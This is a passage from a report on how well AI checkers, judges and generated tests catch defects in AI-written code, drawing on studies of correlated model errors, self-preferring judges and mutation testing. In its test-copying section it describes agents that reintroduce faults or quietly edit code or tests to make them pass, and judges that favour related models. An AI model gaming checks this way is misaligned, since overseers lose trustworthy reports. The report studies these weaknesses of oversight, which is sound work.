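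Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to this agreement. On HELM, a shared company added 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13.5 points higher. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5. Common ancestry therefore has an effect separate from that of accuracy, but two accurate models from unrelated companies can still share many errors.

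Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It adjusts for the fact that two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. An earlier measure, error consistency, also makes this adjustment but treats any two wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

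For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *c*_obs. The agreement expected from independent models is

*c*_exp = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × average of 1/(*k* − 1)

where *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *k* is the number of options. CAPA is then

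*κ*_p = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always put their full probability on one option. By chance they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 86%, CAPA is (0.86 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.60. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would.

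Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

#### Measurements on 2026 models

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same pattern in current frontier models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

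Changing the provider made little difference to the correlation between judges. Among the study's six frontier judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's three Gemini models. Between a frontier judge and a small open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, it was only 0.07. Adjusting for item difficulty hardly changed the correlation among frontier judges. But the difficulty measure was based on the open-weight models' errors, which may not identify the items that are hard for frontier models.

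In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models and found that errors were only slightly more correlated within a provider's family than between families. The correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Similar capability may matter more than family. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an error consistency of 0.78 between a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Gemma model from another family, the highest of any two different models in the study.

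A strong model can differ from weak ones and still share errors with other strong models. This may explain why these results seem to contradict Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models overlapped less with others. Most of the other models in that study were weaker and made simple errors that the stronger ones avoided. The low correlation Hossain found between frontier and open-weight judges fits this explanation.

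*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had an average error overlap of 16.1% when checking research tasks and 20.6% when checking coding tasks. Some were strict and others permissive, so they made different kinds of errors. This suggests more independence, but the overlap can't be called low without a baseline. If two checkers were each wrong on 15% of items and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 8% of the items that either got wrong.

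Adding more checkers helps less when their errors overlap. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model.

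### Judges give higher scores to similar models

A judge can also accept a related model's wrong answers without solving the problem itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. They measured each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge from its answers to the same questions in multiple-choice form. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on multiple choice and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

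All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. The judges were open-weight models of at most 72 billion parameters. The experiment also can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody made a model less similar while keeping its ability the same.

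Newer judges vary in how much they favour their own runs. *K-Bench* (2026) measured how much higher each judge scored its own runs than other models' runs, and compared that gap with the gap in the other judges' scores. GPT-5.6-sol gave itself an extra 0.83 points, about twice the difference between the top two models on the leaderboard, while Grok 4.5 gave itself only 0.11. GPT-5.6-sol also ranked the related model GPT-5.6-luna second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

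Some of a model's favouritism toward its own work depends on how the work looks. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other judges preferred Claude's code about 64% of the time. Claude Haiku's extra preference disappeared once the researchers normalised the code's surface style. A team can remove this bias by reformatting code before review, but reformatting doesn't correct a mistaken belief that the builder and checker share.

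#### Inheritance through training data

Models from different companies can become related when one learns from another's output. This happens through distillation, where developers train one model to imitate another, and through training on synthetic data, which consists of model-written examples. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested whether this influences judges. One model generated training answers, a student model learned from them, and a judge related to the generator then compared students. The favouritism score averaged 19.3% when the generator descended from the judge and the student learned from the same instructions as the generator, and 8.9% when the judge and generator were only from the same series.

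The students in the inheritance experiment were Mistral models much weaker than today's coding agents. The experiment measured preference, so it supports the idea that inheritance can occur through synthetic data, but it doesn't measure what share of code defects a distilled checker would miss. Training data may also contribute to the similarity between frontier models. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers to reduce this influence, but developers can train on another company's output.

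### Choosing between a strong relative and a weaker outsider

The most direct test of a checker is to give it wrong work from known sources and count what it accepts. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the terms used earlier, this is *d* − P(defective | pass), so the gain is zero when the accepted answers have the same share of defects as all the answers.

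The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family. The checker accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

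Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten current models as code reviewers. For each model, they took 109 wrong programs it had written and paired each with a correct program it had written for the same request. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 programs without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run tests. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong programs but 37–52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of the others'.

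The models that wrote these wrong programs had already submitted them as finished, so a model reviewing its own code was looking at errors it had missed before. This also happens in a software factory, so the comparison is useful for estimating *m*. It supports using a different model as the checker, but the figure for other models' code includes code by models from the same provider as the reviewer, so it doesn't show how much changing provider adds.

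The GPT reviewers accepted less of the wrong code, but they also rejected 41–58% of correct programs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are defective, and a reviewer accepts 45% of the defective programs and rejects half of the correct ones. Then 90 defective and 400 correct programs pass, so the share of defective programs falls only from 20% to 18.4%.

#### When each checker gives fewer false passes

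The choice depends on how many of the builder's defects come from misconceptions that its family shares. Call this share *s*. In an invented example, a strong checker from the same family misses 90% of the defects caused by family misconceptions and 10% of the others. A weaker checker from another family misses 35% of both kinds. Then

*m* = 0.1 + 0.8*s* for the strong relative, and *m* = 0.35 for the weaker outsider.

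The two are equal when *s* is about 31%. The table gives the number of false passes among 200 defective outputs. Its last column is calculated assuming that the two checkers' errors are independent within each kind of defect.

| Share of defects from family misconceptions | Strong relative | Weaker outsider | Output must pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 70 | 13 |
| 31% | 70 | 70 | 24 |
| 50% | 100 | 70 | 35 |

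If a checker from the builder's model lineage rejects 5% of sound outputs and a checker from a different lineage rejects 20%, then out of 800 sound outputs the first rejects 40 and the second 160. If an output had to pass both, they would reject about 192, assuming their false alarms are independent.

Nobody has measured *s* for current coding agents, but the figures from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough estimate for judging. Treat one frontier judge as the builder and a second judge as a checker that makes the same choice again. If their error rates are *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

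*m* = *q* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)) / *p*

The six frontier judges were right 89% of the time on average, and the five open-weight judges 66%. These averages give the following values.

| Second judge | Errors missed | Correct choices rejected | Wrong share of accepted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, same provider | 47% | 7% | 5.8% |
| Frontier, different provider | 48% | 6% | 6.0% |
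| Open-weight | 43% | 33% | 7.4% |

The open-weight judge misses slightly fewer of the builder's errors because it rarely makes the same ones. But it also rejects a third of the correct choices, so a larger share of the choices it accepts are wrong. It is the better judge only where a false pass does far more harm than a false alarm, as it can in access control. The difference between the two frontier judges is too small to matter.

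The evidence for switching to a different model is therefore stronger than the evidence for switching to a different provider. A team that always uses the builder's own model as the checker can expect more false passes, but a competitor's model of similar strength may be little better than another model from the same provider. The best way to choose is to test the candidates on real defects from this builder and on sound outputs, then compare how often each one misses a defect and how often it rejects a sound output.

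Different models may also search for the same kinds of bug. *PROBE* (2026) asked coding agents to find bugs in existing projects and compared their reports with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. All the agents reported similar types of bug, and too many were local errors such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons. The best setup found only 20.8% of the bugs in the maintainers' fixes. Within a type of bug, separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes, so repeated searches by one model are likely to return to many of the same places.

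## Tests written by language models and the errors they copy

A checker can also copy a mistake that it would not have made alone. This can happen when it reads the builder's code before writing its tests, as it does in most tools that generate tests with language models. Because the mistake comes from the code, the checker can copy it even when the two models are unrelated and the task is easy.

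### How a test comes to confirm a bug

A test needs an expected value to compare with the code's result. Often no document states that value, so the model has to infer it, and the most detailed description it has is the code itself. If the code is faulty, a test can end up confirming the fault in four steps:

1. The model reads the code and works out what it returns for some input.
2. The model assumes that this result is intended and writes an assertion that requires it.
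3. The harness runs the test, which passes because the code does what the assertion requires.
4. When somebody later corrects the code, the test fails.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example based on a real bug in Apache Commons Lang, a Java library. The method StringUtils.equals should return true when two text objects contain the same characters, even if they are of different types, such as String and StringBuilder. The faulty version uses String's comparison method, which returns false whenever the other object isn't a String. The correct version uses that method only when both objects are Strings and otherwise compares the characters.

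Zhao and colleagues gave the correct and faulty versions of the method to the same model with the same prompt template. Both times, the model wrote a test that compares the String "abc" with a StringBuilder containing "abc". Given the correct code, it wrote assertTrue, which requires the method to return true. Given the faulty code, it wrote assertFalse. The model had chosen an input that exposes the bug, but it took the expected result from the faulty code.

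Tests that check nothing are a smaller problem. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests written by a Qwen3 model and found that 0.06% contained an assertion that is always true. Another 7.2% had no assertion and could fail only if the program crashed.

#### Tools that keep only passing tests

Many test generators repair or discard any test that fails on the current code. This makes sense for regression testing, which checks that later changes don't break behaviour that already works. But if the current code is faulty, the tool throws away the tests that reveal the fault.

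Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the effect on 145 past code changes in three Python projects. They planted small faults in and around the changed functions, and kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write a test that caught it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and wrote a test for each faulty version. The researchers ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code. They also kept tests that still failed on the faulty code after several attempts, although an ordinary tool would have dropped them.

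| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Confirms the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Makes no distinction | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Is wrong or broken | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In every project, tests that confirmed the fault were at least three times as common as tests that revealed it. If a tool kept only the passing tests, 11–29% of them would confirm the fault and none would reveal it. These shares apply to code that contains a fault the existing tests miss, so they would be much lower across all the tests a project receives.

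One planted fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the function raised that error. A person would probably have wondered why the function failed with its own defaults, but the model's only description of the change was the code.

Charoosaei and colleagues followed these tests through later changes to each project and found that between 83% and 91% still confirmed their fault at the end of the period studied. Once somebody fixes the fault, such a test fails on correct code, and an agent told to make every test pass may then reintroduce the fault. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) similarly warns that wrong expectations in an agent's own tests can misdirect its repairs.

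### What changes when the model can see the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compares tests for the same faults written with and without sight of the code, to measure how much harm seeing it does. The study used five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from three collections of Python problems (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench), and each problem had a correct program for comparison.

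Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers kept only those with faults that were hard to expose. In one condition, the model wrote tests in the same session as the faulty program, as happens when a user asks for code and then for tests. In the other, the model wrote tests in a new session and saw only the task description. The researchers counted a fault as found if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

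The tests written from the description found about 25% of the faults, while those written after the code found about 14%. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models.

The researchers also gave models the code in a new session, with and without the task description. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the change was not statistically significant for any model. Removing the code and keeping the description raised detection by 13.2 points. When given both, the models apparently relied mostly on the code.

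Asking models to reason more carefully didn't help. Konstantinou and colleagues had them summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check their tests against a list of questions. With each method, the fault detection rate was 13–16 points lower on average than with the description alone. Claude Haiku wrote 7,789 tests with the checking method and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults.

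Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was also similar. For Claude Haiku, it was 97.3% for tests written from the description and 97.4% for tests written in the session that contained the code. The difference was no more than about 1.5 percentage points for any model, so a team that looked only at coverage would not have noticed the drop in detection.

These 14% and 25% figures come from a set-up in which the researchers kept tests that failed and let the models repair only tests that would not compile. A tool that also discards or rewrites failing tests would have found almost none of these faults, however good its first drafts of the tests were.

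### Reaching a fault and recognising it

A test triggers a fault if it uses an input on which the faulty program and a correct one give different results. It detects the fault only if its assertion also requires the correct result. The detection rate is therefore

share of faults detected = share triggered × share of triggered faults with a correct assertion

The StringUtils.equals test with assertFalse triggers the bug but does not detect it. Konstantinou and colleagues found signs of the same pattern across their experiment. Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates, but often the lowest triggering rates. Seeing the code may help a model choose inputs that trigger bugs, but it then tends to assert the wrong results. The researchers did not judge each assertion separately, so this explanation rests on ruling out the number of tests, coverage and triggering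 as causes.

The gap is larger in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), which used the same five models on four collections of tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Tasks | Faults triggered | Faults detected | Detected share of triggered faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 31.6% | 3.2% | 10% |
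| MBPP | 37.6% | 2.7% | 7% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 53.2% | 8.0% | 15% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.3% | 4.3% | 7% |

On BigCodeBench, the tests reached well over half of the faults but detected about one in fourteen of those they reached. Adding inputs would do little to improve such a suite, because its tests already run the faulty behaviour and pass. These detection rates are lower than the 14% in the other experiment, perhaps because Hamidi and colleagues ran the test generator with its default settings, which allow repairs beyond compilation errors.

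#### Why these rates are so low

Both teams selected faults that were hard to detect. Konstantinou and colleagues removed programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the faulty program that failed the fewest for each task. Hamidi and colleagues collected 73,785 faulty programs and discarded 43,272 that failed at least a quarter of the tests. They also kept only the hardest fault to detect for each task and model, which left 6,066.

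This selection lowers the triggering rate. If a fault affects a share *p* of the inputs a test writer might choose, then at least one of *n* independently chosen inputs triggers it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five tests, that probability is 97% for a fault that affects half of the inputs, but only 10% for a fault that affects 2% of them. A test can detect only the faults it triggers, so the detection rate falls too. Hard faults also tend to involve unusual inputs, for which the correct result is probably less obvious.

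The 14% detection rate applies only to hard faults, so the tests probably miss less than 86% of all the faults a builder makes. Suppose that 60% of a builder's faults are easy, about the share that Hamidi and colleagues discarded, and that the tests catch 95% of them. If the tests catch 14% of the hard faults, *m*, the chance that a defective output passes, is 0.37. If they catch 25%, it is 0.33. Among 200 defective outputs, raising detection of hard faults from 14% to 25% by hiding the code from the test writer would prevent about nine false passes, reducing them from 75 to 66.

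The rates for hard faults become more relevant as the builder works, because it repairs the easy faults first.

### Inputs that the tests leave out

Other faults survive because no test tries the input that would trigger them. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines these omissions in 14,320 generated test files, each for one Java function. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the tests for 895 complex functions using four prompting methods. About 80% of the files compiled and ran successfully. After also excluding placeholder files that tested nothing and a few unclassified cases, the researchers studied 72% of all the files in detail.

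For each function, they listed the special inputs that its parameters allow and counted how many the tests used. The tests covered true and false in more than 93% of cases, but null, Java's marker for a missing object, in only 34.8%. The tests included empty text or lists in 38.8% of the cases where they applied, and negative numbers in 23.8%. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments.

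The tests also rarely checked how a function handles errors. Shi and colleagues emptied each catch block, the Java code that runs when something goes wrong, and reran the tests. The tests failed in only 10% of cases (a score of 0.100). In the rest, either no test reached the block or no assertion depended on what it did. The score was 0.312 for default branches, which handle any value the programmer did not list separately.

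Assertions were stronger when the function returned a simple value. When the researchers changed a true-or-false result that the tests had reached, the tests caught about 90% of the changes. When they replaced a returned object with one of the same type that held default values, the tests caught 53 of 163 changes (33%).

Shi and colleagues treated the original functions as correct, so their study measures what the tests would miss, not how often they copy a bug from the code. They counted as wrong the 623 tests whose assertions contradicted the code. In a software factory, the code itself may be wrong, and some tests like these would be worth keeping.

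Inputs missing from a test suite matter more when the builder forgets them too. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a function that turns a range such as "2-5" into a list of numbers. The function rejected reversed ranges such as "5-1" with a clear message, but crashed with an obscure one when given "1-2-3" or an empty text. Every model they tried left such gaps. If the test writer also thinks only of well-formed ranges, the function passes the tests even though neither the builder nor the test writer copied the other's mistake.

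Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. GPT-5.4 tested null in 33% of the applicable cases when given a plain request, and in 66% when it first wrote a plan of the inputs, branches and errors to cover. Planning therefore helps a model choose inputs, but extra reasoning did not stop it from treating faulty code as correct in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment.

### Writing the tests from the specification

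The main remedy for copying is to write the tests from the specification before the code exists, as programmers do in test-driven development. This works because the test writer can't see the code. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, the models wrote the better tests in a new session that did not contain the faulty programs, although those programs already existed. A team with finished code can therefore get the same benefit by giving a model only the specification in a new session.

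StrongDM's factory keeps scenarios outside the codebase so that the builder can't tailor its code to them. To prevent tests from copying the code's errors, the team would also have to keep the code away from whichever agent writes the scenarios or tests. That separation has to last, because an agent that may rewrite a failing test after reading the code can copy the errors at that stage.

A model that writes tests without seeing the code must still work out the correct output. Hamidi and colleagues took tests that triggered a fault, kept their inputs, and had a model write new assertions from the task description without seeing the code. No suite with the new assertions found more than about 30% of the faults. The best result was for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1.0% to 28.6%. Many gains were much smaller, such as the rise from 2.4% to 4.0% for Claude Haiku's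 faults on the same tasks.

The size of the average gain is uncertain. The improvement appeared only in suites chosen to catch planted faults, while suites chosen for line or branch coverage showed no change. Hamidi and colleagues explain this by saying that the new assertions left the inputs unchanged, but the inputs were also unchanged in the suites that improved.

#### How much the specification has to contain

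Haeri and Ghelichi tested whether the benefit comes from writing more tests or from knowing more about the task. A model wrote a small Python function from a short ticket, and a second model wrote tests without basing the expected results on the function's code. In one condition, the second model had only the ticket and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also had a full list of rules and wrote one test for each. The researchers used hand-written tests that no model had seen to check whether the function was correct after repair.

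The final code was correct 38 percentage points more often when the test writer had the specification as separate rules. The researchers then varied what the test writer received and counted how many of 30 bugs it caught. It caught 2 when it planned its tests without the specification, 27 when it received the specification as an ordinary paragraph, and all 30 when it received the separate rules. Most of the benefit therefore came from the specification's content rather than its format. Even combined, eight test suites written without the rules caught far fewer bugs than tests written with them.

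Tests written from the rules also rejected no correct functions, while tests written from the ticket alone rejected 33% of them. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's examples, the test writer's mistaken expectation pushed a function towards printing "1h 0m 0s" instead of the correct "1h". Konstantinou and colleagues kept only faulty programs, so their comparison can't show whether tests written from the description would also reject more correct programs.

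Haeri and Ghelichi's test writer had a full set of rules, while the builder had seen only the ticket. In practice, a team with such rules would normally give them to the builder too, and this comparison doesn't measure how much the tests would add in that case. The tasks were small, and the rules mostly concerned invalid or unusual inputs. The rules made no difference on eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part.

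If no specification exists, an agent can write one from the code. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, tried this on 90 past bugs from Google's production software. One agent wrote tests directly, while another first described what each function requires and guarantees, then wrote tests. Over five runs, the second agent's tests caught 63.2% of the bugs, 9.8 percentage points more than the first's. Its tests caught a bug 54.9% of the time when the description included the rule the bug broke, and 19.4% of the time when it didn't.

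But both agents worked from the corrected code, and the researchers put the bug back afterwards to see whether the tests would fail. The experiment shows that a written description helps to protect correct behaviour, but not that an agent can recover the right rule from code that breaks it. An agent that describes a faulty function may write the fault into the specification, and tests based on that specification would confirm it.

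*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Nasir U., 2026) reports a pilot study of ten real bugs. Five models wrote assertions from a plain-language requirement without seeing the code, and the assertions matched the requirement more often than they matched the program under test. The researchers had written each requirement after comparing the faulty and corrected code, so it described precisely the behaviour at issue. An everyday request may not mention that behaviour.

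#### When the specification itself is misread

Tests written before the code can't copy its errors, but writing them first won't help if the builder and the test writer misread the specification in the same way. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that a test suite based on such a misreading can detect every planted fault and still assert the wrong business rule.

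Konstantinou and colleagues made the MBPP task descriptions vaguer and found that tests written from them still caught more faults, by 11–14 percentage points, than tests written from the original descriptions together with the code. So an imperfect description can be a better guide than faulty code. But every fault in this experiment came from a program already shown to be wrong using a reference program, and a team working from a customer's request has no reference program to settle what the customer meant.

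Two models sometimes interpret the same unclear wording differently. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) gave models 5,216 ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks and found that one model often wrote incompatible programs for the same request on different attempts. When separate sessions produce the code and the tests, some of these differences will appear as failing tests. The useful response is then to ask the person who made the request what they meant. If the agent instead changes the code or the tests, whichever is easier, the tests will pass and the ambiguity will go unnoticed.

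## Planting faults to measure what a check can detect

A team can estimate *m*, the chance that a defective output passes, by deliberately putting faults into working software and counting how many the check misses. Programmers already judge their test suites this way, using a method called mutation testing. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small fault added, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

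### How mutation testing works

This function returns the smaller of two numbers:

```python
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    else:
        return b
```

*Lecture 2*, a set of university course notes on mutation testing, uses a similar function as its example. A tool makes mutants with simple rules called mutation operators, such as replacing one comparison with another or deleting a statement. It then runs the tests on every mutant. A test detects a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.

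Suppose there are two tests, which require smaller(1, 2) and smaller(2, 1) to return 1.

| Mutant | smaller(1, 2) | smaller(2, 1) | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2 compares a > b | 2 | 2 | Both tests |
| Line 3 returns b | 2 | 1 | smaller(1, 2) only |
| Line 5 returns a | 1 | 2 | smaller(2, 1) only |
| Line 2 compares a <= b | 1 | 1 | Neither test |

The mutant with a <= b takes a different path from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then it makes no difference which one the function returns. No test can detect this mutant, so it is called an equivalent mutant and should not count toward the score. Of the other three, smaller(1, 2) alone detects two, for a score of 67%. From the mutant it misses, we can tell that we should add smaller(2, 1), which raises the score to 100%.

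Researchers calculate the score in two ways:

raw score = mutants detected / all mutants

normalised score = mutants detected / mutants in code that the tests run

A suite that contains only smaller(1, 2) never runs line 5. Its raw score is 2/3, but its normalised score is 2/2 because the mutant in line 5 isn't counted. A suite can therefore get a perfect normalised score without running the whole program.

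Line coverage is easier to calculate but can't replace either score, since a test can run a line without checking its result. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that suites with almost complete line coverage had widely varying mutation scores, and the correlation between line coverage and mutation score was 0.11. Suites with more assertions tended to have slightly lower mutation scores.

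### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Mutation testing assumes that tests able to catch small, simple planted faults, called mutants, will also catch the more complex faults that programmers make. There is good evidence that this assumption, known as the coupling effect, holds for many faults. The keynote *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2024) describes an experiment from ten years earlier that used 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even after the researchers controlled for coverage.

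Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, examined 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. They planted mutants in the lines that each bug fix had changed, then looked for mutants that the old tests missed and the tests written for the fix caught. They found at least one such mutant for 1,043 of the bugs (70%). If programmers had seen that mutant earlier and written a test for it, they would have had a good chance of finding the bug.

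The researchers read 50 of the remaining 459 bugs to find out why no mutant matched them. In 27 cases, a stronger or additional mutation operator might have helped. In the other 23, they couldn't think of a suitable operator, for example because the mistake was in a configuration or a high-level specification. If that sample is typical, mutation testing can't cover about 14% of all the bugs. Petrović and colleagues explain that the method can show whether tests check that an algorithm works as written, but not whether it is the right algorithm. A high mutation score is therefore no evidence against a shared misreading of the task.

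Many mutants also have little to do with real faults, but a mutation score gives every mutant equal weight. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault.

A team with a record of past bugs can select mutants that resemble them. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) measures the resemblance with the Ochiai coefficient, which is the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the real bug, divided by the square root of the product of the number of tests that fail on each. If the bug makes four tests fail, the mutant makes nine fail, and three tests fail on both, the coefficient is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. A value of 1 means exactly the same tests fail.

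### Mutation scores of tests written by language models

These studies mostly concern tests that people wrote. Zhao and colleagues examined whether mutation scores also predict how well model-written tests find real bugs. They used 318 Java methods that each have a buggy and a corrected version. Eleven models wrote 101,123 tests in 13 configurations, since some models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

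For the mutation analysis, the researchers gave the models the corrected version and planted mutants in it to calculate the scores. They then ran the same tests on the buggy version, and counted a bug as detected if at least one test passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

Configurations with higher average raw scores found more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. With only 13 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.96. The normalised score had a correlation of 0.49, which was not statistically significant. Its correlation may be lower because the normalised score ignores code that the tests never run, which can also contain real bugs.

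Within a single model, however, the correlation was weak. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 methods at random and compared the average mutation score of the test suites for those methods with the share of bugs found. A team can therefore use raw scores to choose which model should write its tests. But if one of that model's suites scores higher than another, that is little reason to expect it to find more real bugs.

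Earlier studies of human-written tests had found that much of the correlation disappeared once all suites had the same number of tests. But for model-written tests, the correlation across models remained between 0.70 and 0.83 when Zhao and colleagues fixed the number at three, five or ten tests per method.

#### Code that is already faulty

Mutation testing assumes that the original code is correct. It requires a suite that passes on that code, because a test that already fails can't show whether a mutant makes a difference. If the code is faulty, this requirement excludes any test that reveals the fault, while tests that assert the faulty behaviour can still earn a high score.

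A builder's new output may already be faulty, so a team can't measure its checker on that output directly. Instead, the team can plant faults in older code that has worked well in production, or in code where past bugs have been fixed. The resulting *m* may be too low if the checker reads the code before writing its tests, because in normal use it will sometimes read faulty code and copy the fault into its tests.

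### Mutants in industrial use

Google shows programmers individual mutants that their tests missed and doesn't calculate an overall score. A few of these mutants appear beside each code change during review, as suggestions for further tests. In Petrović and colleagues' data, which cover almost 15 million mutants, programmers wrote more tests for files in which they had seen more mutants. Tests were also more likely to catch later mutants in those files.

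Google's system makes mutants with fixed operators. Meta has used a language model to plant faults of a chosen kind, as Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe. The system starts from a concern such as privacy and works as follows:

1. The model receives a description of a past privacy fault and writes a version of some existing code with a similar fault.
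2. The system keeps this mutant only if the code builds and the existing tests still pass, which means they miss the fault.
3. The model judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original.
4. If it does, the model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
5. The system runs the test to confirm this, and an engineer decides whether to keep it.

Meta applied the system to 10,795 Android classes (units of program code). The system produced 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests, and judged 4,660 of them different from the original. From these it generated 571 new tests. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%. They judged 36% of the tests they rated relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 covered no additional lines of code, so a tool that kept only tests that increase coverage would have discarded them.

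The acceptance rate measures whether engineers found the tests useful, not whether the tests prevented real faults. WhatsApp engineers accepted 56% of their tests and Messenger engineers accepted 90%, although the WhatsApp engineers rated theirs at least as relevant to privacy.

The model often failed to plant a fault. Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants by hand and found that 137 were equivalent to the original. In 93 of the 381, the model had only added a comment announcing a bug. Even perfect tests would get a mutation score of only 64% on this sample if the equivalent mutants were left in. The model identified 47% of the equivalent mutants on its own. When the system also removed comments and identical copies automatically, the figure rose to 96%.

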